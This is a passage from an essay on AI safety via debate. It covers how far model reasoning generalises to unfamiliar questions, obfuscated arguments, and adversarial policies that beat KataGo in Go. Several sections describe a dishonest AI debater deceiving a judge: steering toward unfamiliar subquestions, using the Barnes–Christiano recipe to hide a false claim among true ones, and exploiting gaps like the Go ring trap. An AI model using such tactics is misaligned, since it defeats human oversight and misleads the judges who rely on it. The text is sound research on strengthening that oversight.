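| Accuracy when answering at once | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

The model's fast answers were fairly accurate at the length it had practised but almost useless at three times that length. In another experiment, one operation appeared in training only on its own, never in a chain. When that operation was reversal, the model still got 87% of nine-step questions right if it wrote out the steps, but only 6% if it didn't.

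There is a simple reason why this can work. Suppose that step *i* goes wrong with probability ε<sub>*i*</sub> when everything before it is right. The final answer can be wrong only if at least one step is, so for *T* steps

probability of a wrong answer ≤ ε<sub>1</sub> + ε<sub>2</sub> + … + ε<sub>*T*</sub>.

Liang and colleagues prove a theorem of this form. Their version uses a training loss instead of the error rate, and its constant depends on the length of each step but not on the number of steps. The question as a whole can be completely new, as long as each step resembles the steps in training. If the steps are also unfamiliar, each one adds a term to the bound that measures how much it differs from the steps in training.

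For the right kind of question, writing out steps achieves something like random self-reduction, because it replaces one strange question with several ordinary ones. Randomness guarantees ordinary pieces in a linear function, but nothing guarantees them when a model writes out its steps. The storage engine may be a favourable case. No one has asked the reviewer about this engine before, but its source code consists of loops, function calls and file operations that the reviewer has seen millions of times. The work takes many steps, though each is familiar, and mistakes accumulate along the way. If the reviewer misjudges one step in a thousand and has to follow 200 of them, it will reach a wrong conclusion almost one time in five.

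Models also need practice at chaining operations together. When Liang and colleagues trained only on single operations, accuracy with written steps was 92% on three-step questions and 22% on nine-step ones. The written steps must also be complete. Leaving out the current string and the list of remaining operations lowered accuracy on seven-step questions from 85% to 68%. But the training problems can be shorter than the test problems. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning on problems of at most four steps generalised to problems of up to eleven.

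### Rare versions of common tasks

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes reasoned for longer when a task was unfamiliar. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it common tasks and rare variants of them. Its accuracy was 100% when it made acronyms from the first letters of a list of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. It also used far more tokens to decode messages in which each letter was shifted by 12 places instead of the usual 13. On the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost the same.

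Harder versions of the tasks also produced differences in accuracy. When every word in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was noticeably better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. Extra computation hid the effect of unfamiliarity on accuracy only when the tasks were easy.

A newer test, *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in Python and in five esoteric languages, which people invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, has about 685,000 projects labelled Python, 2,028 labelled Brainfuck and 11 labelled Shakespeare, a language whose programs look like plays. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. No model solved more than about 11% in any of the esoteric languages, even with full documentation in the prompt, and nearly all the problems solved were in the easiest of four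 tiers. Three worked examples raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average. In an earlier study that the paper cites, examples had raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python, so examples seem to help more when models can connect them to something familiar.

It is hard to say how much of this gap is due to unfamiliarity. The languages are designed to be difficult, and a human programmer would also struggle to sort a list in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra attribute the results mainly to scarce training data, but the ranking of languages by model performance doesn't fully match that explanation. Befunge-98 has fewer GitHub projects than Whitespace (86 against 125), yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved no problems in Whitespace.

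The kinds of error are more relevant to debate. In the programming languages Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70–100% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before the program started. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its programs were usually valid code, and their most common fault was doing the wrong thing when run, because a little familiarity with the language had made its answers plausible but not correct. An honest debater would be better off failing before the program starts, because it would at least notice that it didn't know the language.

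A follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, gave six coding agents a workspace where they could edit files and run programs before submitting them. According to *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026), an article about the follow-up, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems across four of the languages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, and Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%. In the first test, GPT-5.4 had never scored above about 11% in any of these languages. Instead of writing the strange language directly, the strongest agents often wrote Python programs that generated it, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. They then ran the results to see whether they worked.

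So the models' fast answers didn't work in these languages, but fresh computation did, at least for the models that could organise it. Skill at familiar work did little to predict which models could. The six agents scored within 6.6 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary programming, but their scores on this test spanned 88 points.

### When the written steps fail too

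Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written reasoning is itself a learned pattern that breaks down outside the training data. They trained language models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. The first replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the second moves the first letter to the end. They trained the models on three of the four ways to apply two operations in a row and tested them on the fourth, applying the second operation twice.

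The models got everything right on the familiar pairs but only 0.01% right on the new pair. On the new pair, they wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly every time and then almost always gave the wrong final answer. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five. With further training, the models quickly learned the new kind of example, even though it made up only about 0.015% of the training examples.

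Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that such an experiment is weak evidence about reasoning models. The main model had only about 600,000 parameters. The task was also to apply a fixed rule, which left no room to weigh alternatives or to notice a mistake and go back, and that is much of what reasoning models do. And the paper never compares the models with people, who also reason worse outside their own field. The objection about size is the weakest, because Zhao and colleagues also trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, and saw similar trends. The objection about correcting mistakes is stronger, given that the coding agents succeeded largely because they could run a program, see it fail and try something else.

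Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that limits the error on new questions to the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the distributions of training questions and new questions, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). But if none of the new questions occurred in training, the distance is 1 and the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so the theorem gives no information about whether the model will answer correctly. Liang and colleagues measure the distance one step at a time, so a new combination of old steps may have a distance of zero.

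The two experiments still gave opposite results on very similar tasks. The most likely explanation is that their training data differed in variety. A model that has seen only three pairs of operations can get all of them right without learning either operation in a pair as a separate step that it can reuse. With five operations in chains of three, there are up to 125 sequences, and learning the operations separately becomes the easier way to get them right. The chains in the second experiment also recorded which operations remained. If variety is the explanation, whether written reasoning carries over to a new question depends on whether the model practised the parts in many different arrangements during training. Large commercial models certainly get this practice for ordinary code, but it is much less certain that they get it for arguments about crash recovery.

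### From checkable questions to looser ones

Many researchers are more optimistic than these experiments might suggest, because of what they see models do every day. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch for debate, argued in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect them to "generalise usably from verifiable domains to looser questions". On this view, a model that learns from problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, should also do reasonably well on questions of judgement. For Pfau, the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make this generalisation more reliable.

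He also proposed testing it with a debate about whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem. The debaters would see the proof, but the judge would not. A dishonest debater could invent a different valid proof, so checking the logic would not show whether the textbook's proof uses the theorem. The honest debater would have to argue from a sense of which proof is natural, much as a researcher does when giving advice.

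Pfau's expectation is a reasonable reading of general experience, though it doesn't rest on a measurement. But "usably" is a low standard for a debater. An assistant that is right 95% of the time on loose questions is very useful, but a debater that picks the right subclaim 95% of the time at each of six forks gets all six right only about 74% of the time. Beth Barnes, replying to the same post, described intuition that would be good enough, such as mathematical concepts that let debaters see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right.

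The research mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence that models can deal with questions whose answers nobody knew. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in November. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. No training data contained the answer, so models can do more than repeat what they have seen.

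The proof is much weaker evidence of fast intuition. It was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If a line takes about ten tokens, writing the proof out once takes 170 million tokens, before counting failed attempts. A version posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length, so a better view of the problem would apparently have made most of the first proof unnecessary.

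Intuition must still have played a large part. There are too many possible lemmas to try them all, so choosing among them takes a sense of which are promising. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but he said that Claude was well ahead of him by the end. A heuristic that guides a search can be wrong most of the time and still succeed, as long as something catches its mistakes. Lean caught them in the proof, and running the programs caught them for the coding agents. In a debate, the heuristic has to be right each time there is a choice of where to go next, and usually no computer can check that choice.

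### Knowing the answer and being willing to give it

All of this evidence is about competence, meaning whether a model can find the right answer to a new question. Honesty also requires a disposition to give that answer. A reviewer might work out that the storage engine loses data after a power failure and then argue that it doesn't, because that kind of argument won in training. Competence and disposition can carry over to new questions to different degrees, and testing one shows little about the other.

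Thinking longer about an unfamiliar subject makes up for a model's missing competence, but if the model is inclined to mislead the judge, it will only do so more skilfully. A model may need to learn less about each new subject to be honest than to be competent. For example, a reviewer needs to know a lot about storage engines to find a flaw in one, but it can truthfully report that it hasn't found a flaw without knowing anything about them.

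The evidence on how far dispositions carry over to new situations is mixed, and it comes from tests of general conduct, not from debates. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This lowered the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from acting well oneself. Training on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test carried over worst, improving scores on the test but not in separate audits.

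Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less encouraging. He observes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier, more encouraging finding if a few kinds of training generalize widely and most do not. In debate, a model's record of honest argument about library versions is therefore some evidence that it will be honest about storage engines. The strength of that evidence depends on whether training taught the model to argue honestly or only that false claims about library versions lose.

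### What each kind of novelty costs a debater

New wording is probably the easiest kind of novelty for models to handle, though none of these experiments isolates it in a large model. In the small models that Zhao and colleagues trained, inserting a single meaningless token into a question was enough to cause errors. Large models have seen most ordinary questions phrased in many ways, so any robustness they have to new phrasing comes from their training.

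A debater needs to write only a sentence or two to connect known facts in a new way. If an honest debater has to assess ten subclaims at each of six levels, writing out the connections at 40 tokens each takes only 2,400 tokens. The bigger risk is not the length but that the debater may answer immediately and confidently, without ever writing the connection down.

The computation needed for a chain of reasoning grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the chance of a mistake grows too. A model can handle chains much longer than those in its training, as long as it was trained on the individual steps in many arrangements and writes out every intermediate result.

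Working in a new domain takes far more tokens. The coding agents needed a workspace, repeated trials and a way to fall back on a language they knew, and some still failed. If each of the 60 subclaims required a session of 100,000 tokens, the debater would need 6 million tokens instead of 2,400. The reviewer of the storage engine would also want a machine on which it could cut the power and see what was left on the disk, because reading alone might not show whether it had understood the code.

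## How a dishonest debater can choose unfamiliar subquestions

Debaters choose which questions come up in a debate, rather than meeting them by chance. A reviewer who takes code as it arrives might meet an unusual storage engine once in a million questions, but a coder with a bug to hide can bring the engine into every debate. The dishonest debater has a motive to do this because, when intuition doesn't cover a question, the honest debater has to do new computation, while the dishonest one may only have to keep making claims.

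### Two sources of answers

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models the debaters' shared intuition, called the heuristic, as an oracle, an imaginary device that answers a question in one step, however hard the question is. A second oracle represents human judgement and can also return "I don't know". The heuristic can answer everything that the human oracle can, and more. The model also includes a program that reproduces any of the heuristic's answers using only steps that a person can judge. A debater would have to show the judge a run of this program to justify what it knows by intuition.

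The post considers a case in which that run takes about as many steps as there are items in a language model's training data, while the heuristic takes only the hundredth root of that number. The exponent can't be meant literally (the hundredth root of ten trillion is about 1.35), but the situation is realistic. A reviewer's sense that a certain pattern of code usually leaks memory may rest on millions of programs, too many to examine in a debate.

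Debate is supposed to avoid most of this work. In the simplest version, with the coder defending its change, the steps are as follows.

1. The coder writes out its argument, including an answer to every subquestion it put to the heuristic.
2. The reviewer names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The coder writes out the long, human-checkable version of that step alone.
4. The reviewer names one step of the long version.
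5. The judge checks that step.

More levels save more work only if the reviewer identifies the right step every time. This is easy when the heuristic can answer the questions, because the reviewer can apply it to the same questions and look for a mismatch.

### Ten claims that neither side can check

Suppose the code loses data after a power failure. The reviewer knows this from a failed test but doesn't know the cause. The coder defends the change with ten claims about the storage engine, including that it writes its log before its index, flushes the log to disk before confirming a transaction, and starts recovery from the last checkpoint. Nine of the ten claims are true. The coder and the reviewer consult the same heuristic, which returns "I don't know" for all ten, but no rule stops the coder from asserting them anyway. The reviewer can be sure that at least one claim is false without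 knowing which one to attack.

If the reviewer guesses, it will pick a true claim nine times out of ten. The coder then defends a true claim, and the judge finds nothing wrong with it. If the argument has six levels like this, a reviewer that guesses at every level will reach the error in one debate out of a million. To do better, the reviewer has to work out the answers itself, and the debate no longer saves any work.

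A reviewer looking for a single flaw can stop when it finds one, after five or six claims on average. An honest debater defending a correct answer has a harder task. If the code is fine and a dishonest reviewer asks ten questions about the engine, the coder must answer all ten correctly, because the reviewer can attack any wrong answer.

Building an argument like this takes little knowledge. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for defending any false claim *F*. Take a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely, and assert both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". Together these imply *F*. The first is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, so exactly one is false. A new statement *B* can then be used to split "*A*" into "if *B*, then *A*" and "if (if *B*, then *A*), then *A*", and a third statement can be used to split "if *A*, then *F*" in a similar way. Only one of the resulting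 four claims is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks one at random will find it true more than 99.9% of the time.

The recipe requires the dishonest debater to choose statements it is unsure about. If it knew that *A* was false, an opponent with the same heuristic would know too, and would attack *A*. A debater who follows the recipe will therefore lead the debate towards topics neither side has learned, even if it isn't specifically trying to find unfamiliar ones.

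### When no amount of work is enough

For some subquestions, even fresh computation doesn't help. The dispute over the factors of RSA-2048 is the standard example, because there is a fast way to show that a number has factors without finding them. By Fermat's little theorem, 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime *n*. For *n* = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test, a stronger version of this test, works quickly on numbers hundreds of digits long. Nobody has published a comparably fast method for finding their factors.

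Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a version of the dispute with many claims instead of two. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts that no interval contains a factor. The dishonest debater then divides whichever interval the honest debater picks in the same way, and the debate almost certainly ends with the judge checking a true claim.

The judge can't side with whoever insists that there is a mistake somewhere, because both debaters can do that. If the honest debater offers a proof that the primality test works, the dishonest one can reply that the proof contains an error it hasn't located yet. The honest debater can answer that, as Beth Barnes said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021), the proof is fairly short, so an error in it would be far easier to find than a factor. The judge can therefore treat the failure to find an error as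 evidence for the proof without treating the failure to find a factor as evidence of primality. But in an argument about physics or a storage engine, neither side may be able to show how hard it should be to find a mistake.

A reviewer that does fresh computation can still win the storage engine debate by showing the judge the line of code that confirms transactions before flushing the log. But the case may look just like the factoring one to the judge. A reviewer without the compute to read the source code can say only that one of the ten claims is false and that it doesn't know which.

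### An illustrative bill

Some invented figures show how much steering could matter. Let a heuristic answer cost 1 unit of computation and fresh computation cost 1,000, and let a debate have ten subquestions. The honest debater tries the heuristic on each one and falls back on fresh computation when it gets no answer. If a share *p* of the subquestions is unfamiliar, its expected bill is

10 × (1 + 1,000*p*).

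The honest debater uses 110 units when 1% of subquestions are unfamiliar and 10,010 when all of them are. The dishonest debater uses about 10 in both cases, because it consults the heuristic ten times and asserts something whatever the result.

The average of 110 units is misleading, because hardly any debate needs close to that amount. About 90% of unsteered debates contain no unfamiliar subquestion, and the honest side needs 10 units. Another 9% contain one, and the honest side needs 1,010. A developer who set the budget from experience might well choose 1,010 units, which would be enough for 99.6% of unsteered debates. In a steered debate, the same budget covers fresh computation on only one of the ten subquestions. If exactly one claim is false, a reviewer who checks one and then, if necessary, guesses among the other nine will find the false one only 20% of the time.

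The dishonest debater has made unfamiliar questions a hundred times as common as in training by steering the debate toward them. *K* in the earlier bound is therefore 100, so a heuristic that fails on 1% of training questions may fail on every question in this debate.

The figures of 10,010 and 10 are extremes. A reviewer who stops at the first flaw does 5,510 units of work on average. The dishonest coder may need more than 10 units, because under the rules it must spell out whichever claim its opponent picks. It can bluff again with ten more unfamiliar claims for another 10 units, but only while the judge still can't check the claims directly. If it has to do the fresh computation for one claim, its total rises to 1,010 units, about a tenth of the honest reviewer's maximum.

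### What happened when people debated

The evidence that obfuscated arguments arise in practice comes mainly from experiments in which people played the part of AI systems. Barnes and colleagues ran the first of these in 2019, and Barnes and Christiano reported on the later ones in December 2020. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics question, another defended a wrong answer, and a judge who knew less physics had to pick between them. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short and tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.)

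The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters evaded questions, pretended not to understand them, and drew attention away from the weak parts of their case. The researchers therefore split debates into rounds. In each one, each side made a few claims and objected to the other's, and one disputed claim became the subject of the next round. As a precaution, they let the dishonest debater choose that claim, so an honest debater had to be able to win without controlling the direction of the debate.

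Later rules let either debater choose the next topic by giving up a small part of its score. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is wins those points back when it gets there, while a dishonest debater who keeps giving up points to attack a sound argument never recovers them. But an honest debater facing an unfamiliar question is in much the same position as the dishonest one, because it gives up points to search for a flaw and may not find one.

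Once the new rules had dealt with the simpler tricks, the researchers found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They built such arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument was a tree of subclaims, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

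Honest arguments could look much the same. The researchers partly wrote out two of them, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of its tree expanded. The largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was over whether a claim was practically certain or 96% likely. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect. Such small differences matter in a long argument because 30 independent claims have a 74% chance of all being true if each is 99% likely, but only a 29% chance if each is 96% likely.

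A fairly good intuition doesn't necessarily help, as Barnes and colleagues show with a counting problem. Suppose the debaters can count exactly over short intervals but can only estimate over long ones. The dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. It then gives counts for the two halves that are each about 4 too high, which is within the uncertainty of the estimate, and it divides the error in the same way at every later split. After ten splits there are 1,024 short intervals, and only about 8 of them have a wrong count. An honest debater who must choose a half at random each time will reach a wrong count less than 1% of the time.

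These experiments make obfuscation a serious possibility, but they don't show how often it would work, and the conclusions drawn from them rest a good deal on judgement. Barnes told Filan that her team had not robustly shown that people can obfuscate in this way. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that someone could get good at it with practice. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could spot the errors. Irving, commenting under the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, said that later experiments have been too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem.

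### Defending an intuition to a judge

A practised debater can often tell that an argument is suspicious without finding the error. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics, she might be wary of an opponent who went through all the forces when a simpler argument from energy was available. In quantum physics, where she had no experience, she wouldn't know what a reasonable argument looked like. Her sense of what is suspicious is also a learned heuristic, so if a dishonest debater steers the debate to an unfamiliar subject, the honest debater has neither that sense nor the answers.

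Even on familiar questions, this sense is hard to convey to a judge. To discredit an obfuscated argument, the honest debater has to convince the judge that an opponent who made the same complaint about a sound argument should be able to point to the supposed flaw. Barnes and Christiano observe that the honest debater may know this only through "an intuition based on seeing many examples". The judge hasn't seen those examples and has no reason to take the debater's word for it.

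A debate could test the intuition itself if the debaters had a record of how well the heuristic had worked on each training example. The honest debater would state how well it had worked on each half of the training data, and the opponent would dispute one of the figures. They would then keep dividing the disputed half until the judge had a single example to check. But Barnes pointed out to Filan that an efficient model will not keep a record of how its heuristic did on each piece of data. Without that record, neither debater can say which half contains a false figure. The honest debater would have to go back through the training data, which amortization was supposed to make unnecessary.

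### Finding the questions and sounding right

The illustrative calculation leaves out the effort the dishonest debater spends finding unfamiliar questions. If the debaters are copies of one model, this may take little effort, because both have the same gaps in knowledge. Sharing weights also protects the honest side to some extent. In a comment under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving argues that a debater shouldn't be able to hide a flaw from a similar opponent who can see its reasoning or its context. The dishonest copy therefore needs a flaw that it can't locate itself. If the dishonest debater is a different or stronger model, the honest side loses this protection, and the dishonest debater can steer towards subjects that only it has mastered.

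Because real networks can be confidently wrong, the dishonest debater might have to find weak topics by trial and error. But it can spread the compute for this search over many debates, just as the honest debater spreads the compute for learning to answer. Suppose it takes a million units of compute to find a topic on which the opponent's intuition always fails. If the dishonest debater uses that topic in 10,000 debates, the search takes 100 units per debate, while the honest debater needs 9,900 more units for each of them than for an ordinary debate. The best measurements of how much compute such a search takes come from Go, where attackers have beaten strong programs by leading them into unfamiliar positions.

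The claims also have to sound right, which is difficult in a subject the debater barely knows. Claims as poor as GPT-5.4's programs in Whitespace or Shakespeare would probably not fool anyone, but its Brainfuck programs were usually valid code that did the wrong thing, and claims like that might. A dishonest debater is therefore likely to do best by steering toward half-familiar subjects, where both debaters know enough to make a convincing claim but not enough to check it.

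### Staying consistent under cross-examination

A dishonest debater must also avoid contradicting itself, and the experiments led to a rule meant to make contradictions harder to avoid. In one debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't imply that water spills over. If it means the ice together with the air, it doesn't displace more water. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

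Cross-examination removes this freedom by saving a copy of the debater as soon as it makes a statement. Its honest opponent can later ask the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy was saved before the current dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to the part of the argument now being disputed. If it always gives the same answer, the opponent attacks whichever part of the argument that answer makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. The 2019 rules allowed the opponent to ask the question about ten times and choose which answer to show. Since nobody can copy a human debater, the team had people replay the debate from the original statement when an answer surprised their opponent.

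*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for a different procedure, in which one debater writes out a whole computation and the other points to a single wrong step. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge needs to read only about 23 bits. But the paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so no step is unfamiliar to them and the analysis doesn't count the honest debater's work.

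Questioning saved copies makes it riskier to bluff about a storage engine. Ten claims form 45 pairs, and any pair might conflict. If the reviewer can compare two claims by intuition with 1 unit of work, checking every pair takes 45 units, while working out the ten answers takes 10,000. But claims can be consistent without being true. A debater who says that none of the intervals contains a factor never contradicts itself, and a coder can repeat that the engine flushes its log first every time the reviewer asks. Barnes and Christiano's rules already included cross-examination, and it didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

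### Which claims can a debater obfuscate?

Barnes has since become less certain that her recipe works for every claim. In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, she said it was plausible that the recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. She also thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For instance, a reviewer who can cut the power and look at the disk can test the code without having to find the false claim among the ten.

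A comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests why the recipe might fail. An obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims, so that no single claim looks doubtful. This is easy with prime factors but may be hard in most subjects. One of the most worrying cases is a model that has learned to translate a language from texts in that language alone, since it could never lay out all its evidence for a translation. Even there, a debater who invented a false translation might soon contradict itself, because the same words appear in many other sentences.

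A reply to that comment argues that weak versions of the problem are common but that extra computation resolves most of them. When a debater has to find the best option, it will often know that more work would turn up a better one. Its opponent can win by doing that work. One could settle such a case by giving extra computation first to one side and then to the other, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Factoring is unusual because there is a wide gap between having no factor and having one, and extra computation reveals no partial progress between them.

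Extra computation seems to solve the problem in the storage engine case. With 10,010 units, the reviewer finds the false claim and wins, whereas no amount of reading will help the coder make that claim true. But if every debate gets 10,010 units, the honest side uses all the computation needed to counter steering even when nobody steers toward unfamiliar subquestions. Giving the extra computation to one debate in a hundred, chosen at random, would add only about 100 units to the average. A dishonest debater could still win the other ninety-nine, so the penalty for losing the hundredth would have to outweigh all those wins.

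## Go programs beaten by being led into unfamiliar positions

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. KataGo, an open-source program created by David Wu, plays far better than any person. In 2022, researchers found a way to beat it by steering games into positions that were rare in its training. They also showed how far extra computation can make up for such gaps in training.

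### How KataGo stores the results of search

KataGo combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network makes two fast guesses: a probability for each possible next move, and the chance of winning from here. The search then explores possible continuations, adding one position at a time. Each addition is called a visit. When it is KataGo's turn in position *x*, the search follows the move *c* with the highest value of

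*V*(*c*) + α π(*c*) √(*S*(*x*) − 1) / (1 + *S*(*c*)).

Here *V*(*c*) is the average estimated chance of winning among the positions explored after that move, π(*c*) is the probability the network gave the move, *S* is the number of positions explored so far from a given point, and α is a constant. Most visits therefore go to moves that the network gave a high probability or that have turned out well so far. A move that the network gave a low probability gets very few.

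*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains that KataGo's network learns from self-play to imitate the outcome of the search and to predict who will win. The network can then approximate the search's result without running it. During a game, KataGo also searches further, starting from the network's guesses. The network alone plays like a weak professional. With 128 visits a move KataGo is superhuman, and with 4,096 it is much stronger than the best human players.

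### An opponent that plays badly and wins

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, whose network stayed fixed. During games the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, but it could run KataGo's network on any position, and its search used this to predict KataGo's replies. It started from random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

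The first adversary learned to make KataGo pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and this adversary lost every game. They trained a second adversary against the defended version, and it found a different weakness.

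The second adversary, using 600 visits a move, won all 1,048 games when the defended network played without search, and 95.7% of games when it had 4,096 visits. The adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule, winning 97.3% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits, 82% when it had a million and 72% when it had ten million. Training the adversary took at most about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and a version from about halfway through training won 94% of games against the defended network with 4,096 visits.

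The adversary is not good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it. It also played more than 2,300 games on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is a novice's level.

### A ring of stones that looks safe

Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an enemy group by filling all its liberties. The adversary begins by making a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encircles the ring from outside and captures it, which wins the game.

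In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. Until move 189, it could still have saved the ring with a straightforward move that someone with only a few months' experience might have found. KataGo typically estimates its chance at more than 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website, its estimate can stay high for many moves after its position has become hopeless.

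Wu suspects that information about a group spreads through the network much as if it were travelling around the ring, and that the network has no way to detect when that information has returned to where it started. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. In one test position, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring and dramatically changed the network's evaluation, although the score changed by at most one point and the best next moves stayed the same.

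Rings like this are very rare in ordinary games, so self-play gave KataGo little practice with them, but the adversary produces them consistently. Wang and colleagues examined ten games the adversary lost, and in every one KataGo still formed a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. The adversary had steered KataGo into the position each time, but then missed its chance to capture the ring or let KataGo break out. In terms of the earlier bound, *K* was very large, because a type of position that hardly occurred in training now occurred in nearly every game.

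Once someone has found a gap like this, others can exploit it with little effort. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the public server, and beat it again after giving it nine free stones at the start. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

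### How much safety more search buys

KataGo still lost most of its games against the adversary when its search was increased from 4,096 visits per move to ten million, which raised its win rate from under 3% to 28%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The adversary used 600 visits per move, about half with KataGo's large network and the rest with its own much smaller one, so KataGo was doing roughly 30,000 times as much computation per move.

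The adversary's win rate fell by ten percentage points when KataGo went from one million to ten million visits per move. If every further tenfold increase had the same effect, KataGo would need more than a billion visits per move, or about a week of computing, to win half its games. This is a rough guess, since both win rates come from just 50 games.

Search works much better against shallow traps than against deeper ones. The first adversary's passing trick won 100% of games against KataGo without search, but only about 15% when KataGo had eight visits. KataGo needs more search to handle rings. The researchers took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits a move and went back to the last position in each that it could still have won. With 50,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in five of the ten positions, and with 500,000 it did so in eight.

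Those ten games were against an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The final adversary had trained against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and its traps were deeper. When it beat KataGo with ten million visits, the ring was an average of 8.4 moves from capture at KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in the earlier adversary's wins. If a search has to consider five sensible moves at each turn, looking two moves further ahead takes 25 times as many visits. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move in five positions from games it had lost with a million visits a move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

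Search helps so little partly because the same network guides it. If the network rates the ring as almost certainly safe, the search spends most of its visits elsewhere on the board. Similarly, a code reviewer who opens only the files that look suspicious could read for days without opening the one with the bug.

The example calculation for a steered debate assumed that 1,000 units of fresh computation always produce the right answer. The results in Go suggest that the amount needed depends on how hard the opponent has worked to find a deep trap. An opponent that trains against a debater that can do a lot of computation will learn to favour questions that need even more.

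### Defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring was under attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000.

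In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, posting as lightvector, explained that an early retrained network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, and that the learning would need further rounds of training to "propagate backward" to earlier positions. This follows from how KataGo learns from its own search. Once a network can detect the danger one move before the capture, a search can find it a few moves earlier, and the next network can learn from that search.

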